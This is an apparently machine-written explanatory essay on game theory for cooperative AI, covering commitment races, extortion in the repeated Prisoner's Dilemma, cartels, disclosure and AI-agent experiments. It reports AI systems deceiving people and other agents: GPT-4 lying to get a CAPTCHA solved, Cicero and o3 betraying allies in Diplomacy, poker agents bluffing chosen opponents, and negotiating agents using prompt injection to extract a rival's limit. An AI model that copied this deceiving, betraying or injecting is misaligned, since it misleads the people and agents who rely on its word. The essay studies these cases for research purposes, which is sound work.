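None of these programs protects people who have no program in the game. If the two players are firms that want to keep prices high, the code that solves their dilemma also lets them maintain a cartel in a single sale, without the repeated dealings that cartels usually rely on. Researchers have begun to test language models that can read each other's code, so this problem isn't purely theoretical.

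### Racing to commit

Other commitments don't depend on what the other player does, and whoever makes one first has the advantage. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to visibly lock the steering wheel makes the other give way, so each driver wants to lock first. Researchers call this a commitment race.

Suppose both drivers must decide whether to lock before seeing what the other has done, and that if both wait, they both swerve and get 1 each. If only one locks, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. If both lock, they crash and each gets 0. These are the payoffs of Chicken, so the lock has only moved the game to an earlier moment. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver locks half the time, they crash a quarter of the time, and each gets 0.75 on average.

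If each driver could see the other's wheel before deciding, one would lock theirs, the other would give way, and nobody would crash. But visibility also creates the temptation to lock the wheel, since doing so is pointless if the other driver will never see it. A commitment is most dangerous when the other side will discover it, but only after making its own.

For AI agents, committing "first" need not mean committing earlier in time. An agent that works out what another has committed to will adapt to it, as the second driver does. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it thinks hard about the others, when it is also most likely to make a foolish commitment. Even agents that only want to avoid exploitation can make incompatible commitments. Suppose two contractors finish a job that pays 100, and the first worked 70 hours while the second worked 30. The first thinks pay should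 be proportional to hours and has bound itself to refuse anything below 70. The second thinks partners should split equally and has bound itself to refuse anything below 50. Their demands add up to 120, so neither gets paid.

One proposed defence is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. If two players are dividing 10 and one insists on 6, the other can accept with a probability just under 5/6. The player who insists then expects slightly less than the 5 it would get from a fair split, so it gains nothing by committing first. On average, the defender gets only about 3.3, and about 1.7 of the 10 is wasted. The defence also deters only agents that foresee it. An agent that committed before considering this response will still insist on 6, and so will one that honestly believes 6 is fair.

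Another proposal is a waiting period before commitments become binding. Each agent would see the others' commitments, then confirm or withdraw its own. The two contractors would discover their problem in time. But this works only if everyone uses the same procedure, and it may start a new race over who confirms last.

People seem to get into these races less often than the theory might suggest, partly because they can rarely commit themselves permanently and because a reputation for bullying harms them. An agent that can rewrite its own code may find permanent commitment much easier. Whether it would care about its reputation depends on how often it expects to meet others who know what it did.

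### Promises, threats and pacts against outsiders

One way to tell a promise from a threat is to ask what the other player gets by refusing, with the commitment and without it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row commits to cooperating only if Column does, a Column that refuses still gets 1, as it would have anyway. Row has added an option and taken nothing away. In Chicken, going straight would have paid Column 1.5 against a driver who was still free to swerve, and after Row locks the wheel it pays 0. (The test detects pressure, and pressure isn't always wrong. Workers who pledge to strike together also reduce what their employer gets by refusing.)

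Dafoe and colleagues suggest that multilateral commitments, which need the consent of several parties, may favour cooperation more than one-sided commitments do. This is because nobody has to sign a contract that leaves them worse off. A contract between the two drivers would have them both swerve, and neither would agree to let the other go straight without compensation.

But requiring consent protects only the parties who must consent. Suppose a farmer grows 100 crates of apples at a cost of 4 each, and two shops can resell each crate for 10. If the shops compete, they bid the price up to 10, and the farmer makes a profit of 600. If they instead sign a contract to pay no more than 5, the farmer makes 100 and the shops make 500 between them. The contract is multilateral and benefits both shops, but it fails the test above because a farmer who refuses one shop's offer can no longer get a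 better one from the other. The farmer is in the same position as if a single large buyer had made a one-sided commitment to pay no more than 5.

One-sided commitments can add up to a multilateral one. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states separately commit to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Anyone writing a rule that allowed AI agents to make only multilateral commitments would have to decide how to treat conditional one-sided ones. Banning those would also ban the promise that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma.

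Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more gradual kind of joint commitment, modelled on disarmament. The players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has taken its step before taking the next. The schedule must ensure that nobody can gain by stopping partway, and such a schedule does not always exist. Finding out whether one exists is in general NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large games. If the players can rule out randomised strategies, however, they can always achieve cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this condition may suit AI systems, because a developer can add lines of code that prevent such strategies.

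All of these commitments depend on credibility, and researchers who work on conflict between AI systems have asked whether a better technical understanding of credibility would make threats more common and more effective. A simple example shows why it might. Suppose a buyer must pay in advance for a part that is worth 100 to her and costs the seller 40 to make. If she thinks the seller will deliver with probability p, she will pay up to 100p. At p = 0.1 she offers at most 10, which no honest seller can accept. At p = 0.9 she will pay up to 90, so an honest seller can make and deliver the part, creating 60 of value. Suppose instead that a blackmailer threatens to do 100 of damage, and the victim thinks he will carry out the threat with probability p. The victim will also pay up to 100p, so the same increase in p raises the most the blackmailer can extract from 10 to 90.

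The balance of benefit and harm depends on whether something filters the commitments people can make, as contract law does. For example, nobody can ask a court to jail them if they fail to carry out a threat. A technology that makes both promises and threats credible has no such filter.

### Extortion in a repeated game

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gives a striking example of how understanding can be used to harm others. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who understands the game well enough can force an unequal split on one who doesn't. The extorter cooperates with a probability that depends only on what both players did in the last round. In the version below, her gain is three times her victim's, where a gain is the payoff above the 1 that each would get per round if both always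 defected. Each pair of moves lists hers first.

| Last round | Extorter's gain over 1 | Victim's gain over 1 | Extorter's gain minus 3 × victim's | Chance she cooperates next | Change from her last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| She cooperated, he defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
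| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the change in the extorter's chance of cooperating, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, her chance falls from 1 to 22/26, a change of −4/26. Press and Dyson prove their result with determinants, but a shorter argument works too. Over a long game her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes in the last column must average zero. Every entry there is 1/26 of the entry in the fourth column, so the fourth column must also average zero. Her average gain is therefore three times his, whatever he does.

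The victim does best by always cooperating. The extorter then defects after 4/26 of the rounds of mutual cooperation, and returns to cooperation after 7/26 of the rounds in which she defected. On average, they therefore both cooperate in 7 of every 11 rounds, and she exploits him in the other 4. She averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and he averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If both had always cooperated, each would have averaged 3. She gains 0.73 and he loses 1.09, so extortion also lowers their combined payoff.

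Press and Dyson simulated a victim who kept making small changes to his strategy that raised his own score, against an extorter who demanded a factor of 5. In every run he ended up cooperating fully, which gave her 3.94 and him 1.59. The extorter can set her strategy in advance and doesn't have to track his changes.

Theory of mind can save the victim. If he realises that the extorter may change her strategy in response to his, he can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. If he always defects, both end up with 1, so he loses 0.91 and she loses 2.73. Refusing hurts her three times as much as him, just as complying benefits her three times as much. But if she isn't paying attention and won't change her strategy, he loses the 0.91 for nothing.

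If both players understand the mathematics, they can use it to enforce a treaty that gives each of them an average of 3 points a round. A player can hold the other's average at exactly 3, whatever the other does, by always cooperating after mutual cooperation, cooperating 60% of the time after a round in which only one player cooperated, and cooperating 40% of the time after mutual defection. Similar strategies can fix the other's score anywhere from 1 to 3. Press described the treaty in an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012). Each player sets the other's score at 3, and if one player's score drops, that player lowers the other's by the same amount for the same time. The treaty needs this threat because a partner who always defects against the strategy that fixes their score at 3 still gets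 3, while the player using it gets only 0.5.

So the skill that lets one player extort another also lets them make an enforceable agreement if both have it. This gives some support to the hypothesis that cooperative skill does good when it is widely shared, though two players who both understand extortion need not choose such an agreement.

#### Extortion in larger populations

Extorters do less well when they meet each other. In the same online discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that successful strategies spread, so a successful extorter meets more and more extorters. If two extorters each insist on three times the other's gain, both can be satisfied only if neither gains anything, which leaves each with a payoff of 1.

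Suppose pairs meet at random in a large population where some people are extorters and the rest always cooperate. An extorter averages 3.73 against a cooperator and 1 against another extorter, while a cooperator averages 3 against another cooperator and 1.91 against an extorter. Extorters therefore score higher on average as long as they make up less than 4/9 of the population. If people copy whoever scores higher, extortion spreads until it reaches that share, and everyone then averages about 2.5, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated.

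Extorters do much worse when there are also players of tit-for-tat, who copy the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat gives both players the same average score, so their gains can be in a ratio of three to one only if both gains are zero. Extorters therefore get 1 against these players, who get 3 against each other and against cooperators. An extorter facing tit-for-tat also has a reason to stop, since she can get 3 by demanding an equal split but only 1 by demanding more. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies that foster fairness by refusing to yield.

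*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for large evolving populations. Extorters win head-to-head contests but fare poorly overall, and generous strategies, which cooperate and forgive defection, replace them. This holds when success depends on total score, as it does when well-fed animals have more offspring. Dyson drew a gloomier lesson from a tournament by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, in which a generous strategy scored high but won few of its matches, while an extortionate one did the opposite. He concluded that the strategy with the best outcome is the worst for evolution, which follows only if success means beating one's partner. Two firms competing for the same customers may be closer to that case.

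People facing a machine may also be closer to the lunch scenario than to an evolving population. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer opponents that used either extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one, and more than half of the extorters averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People ended up cooperating about equally with both. Holding out against an extorter makes sense if the extorter might relent, and people may well have assumed that a computer wouldn't. Some AI agents have since learned through training to extort.

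Understanding can hurt both players even without an extorter. Suppose two players know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Then nothing they do in the ninth round can affect the tenth, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first. Each player has to know that the other knows this, and that the other knows that they know it, for about as many steps as there are rounds. As Dafoe and colleagues note, players who can't reason that far ahead may keep cooperating, which gets them 30 each, while players with deeper understanding get 10 each.

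### Proving private information

Agents can also fail to cooperate because one of them knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. War is therefore worth 60 to a strong A and 20 to a weak one. Only A knows whether it is strong. B can offer A part of the territory once, and A fights if the offer is worth less than war.

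If B offers 60, A always accepts, and B keeps 40. If B offers 20, a weak A accepts and B keeps 80, but a strong A fights and B expects only 20. If B thinks A is strong with probability s, the low offer gives B 80 − 60s on average, which is more than 40 when s is less than two-thirds.

When s = 0.5, B makes the low offer, and the countries go to war whenever A is strong. If a strong A could prove its strength, B would offer 60 and there would be no war. This disclosure would harm nobody, since a strong A would get no less than before, B would get 40 instead of 20, and a weak A would still get 20.

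When s = 0.8, B would rather not risk war, so it offers 60 to everyone and there is peace. If A becomes able to prove its strength, B can demand proof and offer 20 to any country that doesn't provide it. If A is weak, it can't hide this by keeping quiet, because B will take silence as an admission. Disclosure doesn't prevent a war in this case, since there would have been peace without it, and it leaves the weak country with 40 less.

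In this model, disclosure helps when uncertainty would have led to a fight, but only exposes the weaker party when uncertainty was already preventing one. The house buyer who reveals her limit of 300,000 is exposed in this way if the seller was going to settle anyway.

Proving its strength can sometimes weaken a side. Suppose A is strong because of a secret weapon, and B could counter it after seeing it, which would cut A's chance of winning from 70% to 50%. After disclosure, war would be worth only 40 to A, so B would offer 40. A does better by keeping the secret and fighting, which is worth 60, even though both sides would prefer a settlement. A trusted inspector who reports only that A is strong would solve this. Dafoe and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that may achieve something similar without an inspector, by letting someone use a piece of information for one narrow purpose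 while its owner keeps the rest private.

Even complete information may not be enough to prevent war. Once both countries agree that A would win 70% of the time, they could draw lots for the territory at those odds and avoid the losses of fighting. A's expected payoff would be 70 instead of the 60 it would get from war, and B's would be 30 instead of 20. But whoever loses the draw may be tempted to fight after all, so the countries also need a way to commit to the result.

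### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody and sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. Dafoe and colleagues think skill at cheap talk plausibly favours cooperation over coercion, because a listener who finds that a channel does more harm than good can ignore it. Locking the steering wheel in a game of chicken is different, because it changes what happens to the other driver even if they ignore it.

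To see when this argument works, suppose an adviser knows whether an investment is good or bad, and the listener knows only that each is equally likely. A good investment earns the listener 10 and a bad one loses 20. Without advice, investing loses 5 on average, so the listener stays out and gets 0. A share h of advisers are honest, and the rest always recommend investing. A listener who follows every recommendation gains 10 when the investment is good, which happens half the time, and loses 20 when it is bad and the adviser is dishonest, which happens with probability (1 − h)/2. The average gain is 5 − 10(1 − h), or 10h − 5.

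Following advice earns 4 on average if nine in ten advisers are honest, and loses 3 if only two in ten are. A listener who knows the share of honest advisers, h, will follow advice when h is above one half and ignore it otherwise, and so never averages less than 0. Talk then either helps or makes no difference, as Dafoe and colleagues suggest.

Communication can hurt listeners who are wrong about h. Someone who believes that nine advisers in ten are honest when only two are will follow the advice and lose 3 each time. They could still ignore the channel, but they don't know when to. A dishonest adviser who gets better at sounding honest raises the listener's estimate of h without changing its true value. A better talker is therefore dangerous only to listeners who can't check the adviser's record. These may include people dealing with a chatbot that has talked to millions of others and has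 perhaps learned what convinces them.

Dishonest speakers cause harm even when listeners are careful. When h is below one half, a wise listener ignores everyone, including the honest advisers, and misses every good investment. Ignoring messages also takes effort if the useful ones arrive mixed with thousands of useless ones.

The right to ignore a message protects only the person who receives it. When two bidders agree before an auction which of them will win, neither wants to ignore the other, and the agreement harms the seller, who never hears the conversation.

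### Patience and punishment

The simplest way to enforce cooperation in a repeated game is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. It works only if players value future payoffs enough. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is low if the players are impatient or if the game may well end before the next round.

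A player who cooperates forever gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). A player who defects against grim trigger gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Mutual cooperation gives the two players a total of 6 per round, compared with 2 for mutual defection.

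Now consider a cartel of n firms. Together they earn a monopoly profit M per round, and each takes M/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of M once, after which the firms go back to competing and nobody earns anything. Keeping to the cartel price pays if (M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For two firms the threshold is again 0.5, because the cartel is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = M, R = M/n and P = 0. Putting these values into the first formula gives the second. But here each round of successful cooperation makes society worse off, by 0.125 in the earlier example of a good that costs nothing to make.

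Anything that helps one of these agreements by making the future count for more therefore helps the other. Faster detection is an example. If the other player takes k rounds to notice a defection, the defector gets T in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If the right-hand side is 0.5, δ has to be at least 0.71 with a two-round delay and 0.87 with a five-round delay. Better monitoring would make both an arms treaty and a price-fixing agreement easier to keep. Pricing algorithms that check rivals' prices every few minutes have very short detection delays.

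Discouraging cartels without discouraging arms treaties requires treating the two differently. One way is to have more competitors, since a cartel of ten firms needs δ to be at least 0.9. Another is to fine cartels. If the authorities impose an expected fine of a tenth of M on each firm for every round in which the cartel holds its price, the threshold for two firms rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the arms treaty is unaffected.

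Punishment can also enforce customs that benefit nobody. Imagine a village where everybody spends 1 in each round on a pointless ceremony. The others shun anyone who skips it, and that person loses 5 in the next round. They also shun anyone who fails to shun. Skipping the ceremony saves 1 now but loses 5δ, so villagers will comply whenever δ is at least 0.2. This custom is easier to sustain than the useful cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the penalty is large compared with the saving, and the calculation is the same whatever the penalty is for.

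The folk theorem, which is a family of theorems, covers all these cases. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that when players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain almost any payoffs the game allows, provided no player gets less than the others could hold them to. Tennenholtz's programs do the same in a single round. The theorem guarantees that good equilibria exist, along with many others.

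Cooperation sustained by punishment can also be brittle. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which players interact on a social network and news of a defection spreads through it. As conditions gradually worsened, the set of players who could sustain cooperation changed abruptly from everybody to nobody. Accidental defections can also undermine cooperation. If each player has a 1% chance of defecting by accident in any round, grim trigger will end cooperation permanently after about 50 rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players would alternate retaliation after one slip, each getting 5 and 0 in turn, for an average of 2.5. This is a good argument for strategies that sometimes forgive, though a player who forgives too readily can be exploited.

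### What such models leave out

Besides omitting outsiders, these games don't let players leave. In reality, a victim of extortion might find another partner, and a farmer might find a third shop. The option to leave would weaken many threats, but it also lets a group that cooperates well refuse to deal with everyone else.

The games also assume that players know the payoffs, or at least the odds, and calculate correctly. Program equilibrium assumes in addition that programs can usefully read each other. Comparing two short texts is easy, but predicting what a large neural network will do from the billions of numbers inside it is much harder. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the theory also assumes the designers choose rationally among programs, and doesn't explain how an agent would learn to choose well by itself.

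Conitzer and Oesterheld show that even agents with good dispositions can need these capabilities, using a game based on the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' goals as close as one likes to those of the people they serve, without changing this equilibrium.

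Finally, listing a game's equilibria doesn't show how often real agents would reach each one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that read each other's code can settle on payoffs of 3 each, 4.2 and 1.2, or 1 each. How often each outcome occurs depends on how the agents learn, whom they meet, and who makes the first demand.

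## Experiments with AI agents in games and negotiations

The important results in these experiments are whether the agents' joint payoff rose with their skill and whether deception or exploitation rose too. Few experiments measure both, and in some settings one of them is impossible. In poker, one player's winnings are another's losses, so better play can't raise the joint payoff. When two agents share a single goal, neither can gain by exploiting the other.

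### Understanding other agents

Researchers first tested language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, on puzzles that psychologists give to children. In a false-belief test, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Someone with theory of mind knows that Anna will look in the drawer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that children usually develop this ability between ages three and seven. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) found that language models match people on some of these tests, but their ability is limited and unreliable. Passing the tests also doesn't show how an agent would use the ability.

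Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, expected theory of mind in language models to do both good and harm. A model that can infer intentions could work out whether a user who asks for help with a tax return wants an adviser, a finished form or a lesson. It could also work out what would make that user buy a product or vote a certain way. As an example of existing deception, Street cited OpenAI's GPT-4, which told a person that it had a visual impairment to get them to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out.

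In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) looked for such behaviour in Texas Hold'em poker. Three agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, played 100 hands in each of 20 sessions. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes from one hand to the next. They also had advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without. Within the first 15 hands, agents with notes were typically predicting what particular opponents would do, and many went on to reason about what those opponents thought of them.

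In all four conditions, agents bluffed by raising on weak hands in 14% to 25% of hands, but only agents with notes bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold. They did so in 18.2% of hands with poker advice and 11.6% without it, although nobody had told them to deceive.

Part of this contrast may come from the method. Language models graded the agents' theory of mind from their notes, so the graders had little evidence to judge agents without notes. The notes also weren't very accurate. Only 55.4% of the 56 descriptions the researchers checked matched the opponent's actual tendency, which chance could explain. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents with a memory aim their deception at individuals than that they understand those individuals well.

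*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) uses a game that rewards helping in one version and misleading in the other. One agent knows which of two boxes holds money, and a second agent has to choose a box. The first agent signals by moving, looking and changing its facial expression, and in three of the ten rounds the two also talk. The researchers told the first agent either to ignore the second agent's beliefs or to try to influence them.

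Yan and colleagues ran 200 trials with each of 11 vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The instruction made no reliable difference. A system with a module for tracking beliefs did far better at both tasks. In the competitive version, the second agent mostly followed the system's signals when the module ignored beliefs, for a score of 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score fell to −0.44 when the module took beliefs into account, which the researchers interpret as successful deception.

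The vision-language models had at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), so their failure is weak evidence about the leading systems. The module's success is more informative, since the same mechanism worked for both guidance and deception. But the experiment's design makes harm easier to detect than benefit, because in the cooperative version the researchers expected the second agent to find the money whether or not the first considered its beliefs.

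#### Do both sides gain?

*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured joint benefit more directly. The researchers trained small language models to write down a guess about what both speakers believed and wanted before replying. At each point in a conversation, the model drafted two guesses and two replies for each guess. The researchers then simulated up to four more turns for every draft, scored how fully each speaker had achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10, and averaged the two scores. They trained the model on drafts that averaged at least 9, or on the best draft if none did.

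Sotopia tests AI agents in simulated social scenes, such as one where two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one of them wants to keep. In the hardest scenes, two copies of a trained 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 6.32 for reaching their goals, compared with 5.26 for two untrained copies. The trained copies also had a higher relationship score, at 2.33 compared with 0.58 on a scale from −5 to 5. So both sides benefited on average when both had been trained.

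Things looked less even when only one side had it. Hwang and colleagues paired the trained model with untrained partners of several sizes and published its score along with the average for the pair, from which one can calculate the partner's score. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for the same model when the researchers only prompted it to consider the speakers' mental states, and the second is for the trained model:

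| Partner's size (billions of parameters) | Model's own goal score | Partner's goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.84 → 4.39 | 6.04 → 6.07 |
| 7 | 4.35 → 4.34 | 6.19 → 6.48 |
| 14 | 4.12 → 4.27 | 7.32 → 7.23 |
| 32 | 3.77 → 4.14 | 7.89 → 7.58 |

Against the largest partner, the model's gain came almost entirely at the partner's expense. Against a partner of its own size, only the partner gained. When the researchers trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, its partner gained in all four pairings, while the model itself gained in only two. Some of these changes are no bigger than the variation between runs, but the results fit poorly with Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that the training benefits both sides.

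The researchers scored goals, relationships and new knowledge, and a lie would not necessarily show up in any of these scores. They warn that others could use the skill for scams and political persuasion. Their method rewards the average of the two speakers' scores, but a developer could use it to train a manipulator by rewarding only one speaker's score.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) reports that, even without extra training, tracking a partner's likely intentions raised a small model's overall Sotopia score by 9.0%, but by only 4.1% in the hard scenes.

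The benefit of understanding another agent also depends on how that agent thinks. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* that agents coordinate worse when they reason about each other at mismatched depths, because they think too little or too much about the other's thoughts. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can each predict which way the other usually steps, both change sides, and collide. Mu and colleagues therefore had an agent estimate its partner's depth of reasoning from past rounds and adjust to it.

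Some games reward lying by design. In a study of agents playing Among Us, where some players hide their role, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents deceived more as they communicated more. Outright falsehoods tended to go with losing, so they looked more like self-defence than a way to win. Theory of mind can also help the person being lied to. *AVCORP* (2026) pairs players' statements with the deceptive tactics behind them and with reasoning about who believes what, so that developers can train systems to detect deception.

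### Honesty and betrayal in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiating in private and then revealing their moves at the same time. Most attacks need another player's support, but nothing enforces a promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, an agent that Meta's research team built for this game.

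Before each message, Cicero predicted what every player would probably do, given the board and the conversations so far. It then looked for a plan that did well against those predictions while staying close to how people play, since human allies are unlikely to support a move that makes no sense to them. From the plan it took its own next move and a desired move for the recipient. A language model wrote a message to fit both moves. Filters then discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Cicero revised its plan as the talks went on.

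The researchers trained the language model on messages from about 40,000 games between people, labelling each message with the moves that the sender and recipient would most probably make. The model thus learned to write messages that matched a given plan. During a game, it was given Cicero's actual plan, so a message was honest if it matched Cicero's intentions when it was sent. Cicero could still change its plan afterwards or not mention an attack.

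In 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Only one player can win outright in standard Diplomacy, so these scores measure what Cicero gained for itself, not what it did for its allies.

*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) examined the published games and concluded that Cicero had deceived people anyway. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. This promise fails even Meta's narrow standard of honesty, because Cicero already planned to break it. The standard would still allow a promise that Cicero meant at the time and dropped two turns later, though the betrayed player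 would notice no difference.

Cicero's ranking may be weak evidence of its cooperative skill. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reports on two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but the paper attributes this to its strategic play and finds that it struggled with deception and persuasion.

#### Welfare and exploitability

*Welfare Diplomacy*, a variant of Diplomacy that Mukobi and colleagues created in 2023, changes the players' goal to collecting as many points as possible. Each year a player earns points equal to the number of supply centres it holds minus the number of armies and fleets it keeps. A player therefore benefits from disarming, provided its neighbours disarm too.

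If two countries each hold five centres for ten years and both disarm, each earns 50 points. If one instead secretly keeps three armies in the first year and takes all the other's centres at the end of that year, it scores 2 in the first year. It then disarms and earns 10 a year for nine years, finishing with 92 points to its victim's 5. Mukobi and colleagues measure welfare by the geometric mean, which for two players is the square root of the product of their scores. The betrayal lowers this from 50 to about 21, but lowers the combined score only from 100 to 97.

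"Welfare Diplomacy: Benchmarking Language Model Cooperation" (2023) tested AI agents in a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players earn points by keeping fewer armies than they could support. Agents running on the best language models of the time reached high welfare but were exploitable. Agents that disarm readily do well with each other and badly against an aggressor, while an agent that kept every army would be hard to exploit but would earn no points. So a high welfare score among similar agents is not evidence that they would do well with unfamiliar ones, and a test of cooperative skill needs to report exploitability as well.

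Newer models have shown the same weakness in the standard game. *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (Alex Duffy, 2025), an article in Every, describes how OpenAI's o3 drew Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 into a coalition by promising a four-way draw, then betrayed and eliminated it. This is an anecdote from a small number of games, but it shows how a less trusting agent can exploit a trusting one.

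### Bargaining between unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model acting for a shopper negotiate a price with another acting for a merchant. The shopper's agent had a budget, and the merchant's agent knew what the merchant had paid for the product. Agents running on different models got significantly different results for the people they represented. Some also went over budget or accepted unreasonable deals.

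These two failures affect joint payoffs differently. In the house sale, where the seller would take 280,000 and the buyer would pay 300,000, every price in between divides the same 20,000 gain. A stronger agent for the seller may push the price from 290,000 to 298,000, which moves 8,000 from one client to the other without increasing the total gain. But a buyer's agent that agrees to pay 310,000 makes a deal its client would have refused, and one that walks away at 285,000 loses the whole 20,000. Better agents on both sides could prevent such mistakes, while a better agent on only one side may just win its client a larger share.

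Small differences in skill also add up, because an agent bargains repeatedly. If a household spends 40,000 a year through its agent and pays 2% more than it would with a better one, it loses about 800 a year. It may never find out, since it doesn't see the prices that other people's agents got. The hypothesis that cooperative skill is beneficial applies only when the skill is widely shared, which might not be the case in a market where richer clients can buy better agents.

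Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, reached more deals and got more value. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for their own side. Some agents concealed their aims, and some used prompt injection, inserting text that the other side's model may follow as an instruction.

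Warmth therefore seems to have helped with both making deals and winning value, which supports the hypothesis. But prompt injection has no close equivalent among people. An agent may be able to write a sentence that makes a weaker agent reveal its limit against its will, which a human negotiator can't do to another person. In such a case, the stronger agent can exploit its partner by understanding how the partner works, even without understanding what it wants.

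### Shaping how another agent learns

Many agents change their behaviour as they learn, and another agent can take advantage of this. Opponent shaping means acting to change how another agent learns. Foerster and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

An ordinary learning agent treats its partner as fixed and adjusts its behaviour in whichever direction raises its payoff. When two such agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always looks better, so both learn to defect. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a learning step, works out how its own behaviour will affect that step, and takes that effect into account when estimating its payoff.

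A simplified repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows how this works. Suppose Row always answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation only a share m of the time. Column cooperates in a share y of rounds, chosen at random, and gradually adjusts y to raise its own payoff. Row then cooperates in a share my of rounds, and over a long game the average payoffs are:

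Row: 1 + 4y − my − my²

Column: 1 + 4my − y − my²

Suppose m and y are both 0.5. If Row treats y as fixed, its payoff falls by y + y², or 0.75, per unit increase in m, so Row lowers m. Once m falls to 0.25, Column does best by never cooperating, and both get a payoff of 1.

A LOLA agent in Row's position also calculates how its choice of m affects Column's learning. Column changes y in proportion to how much this would raise its own payoff, which is 4m − 1 − 2my per unit of y. Raising m by one unit increases this rate by 4 − 2y, which is 3. If Column's learning speed is η (eta), y therefore rises by an extra 3η. Each unit of y is worth 4 − m − 2my to Row, which is also 3. The total effect of raising m on Row's payoff is 9η − 0.75, which is positive if η is above about 0.083. Row then becomes more willing to return cooperation, purely because doing so teaches Column to cooperate.

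In Foerster and colleagues' version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and often learned to play tit-for-tat.

#### From reciprocity to extortion

Shaping a partner towards cooperation doesn't mean treating it fairly. In the simplified game, once m is above 0.5 Column will learn to cooperate in every round. But Row can choose any m above that level, and the outcomes differ:

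| Row's m | Column's share of cooperation after learning | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just over 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
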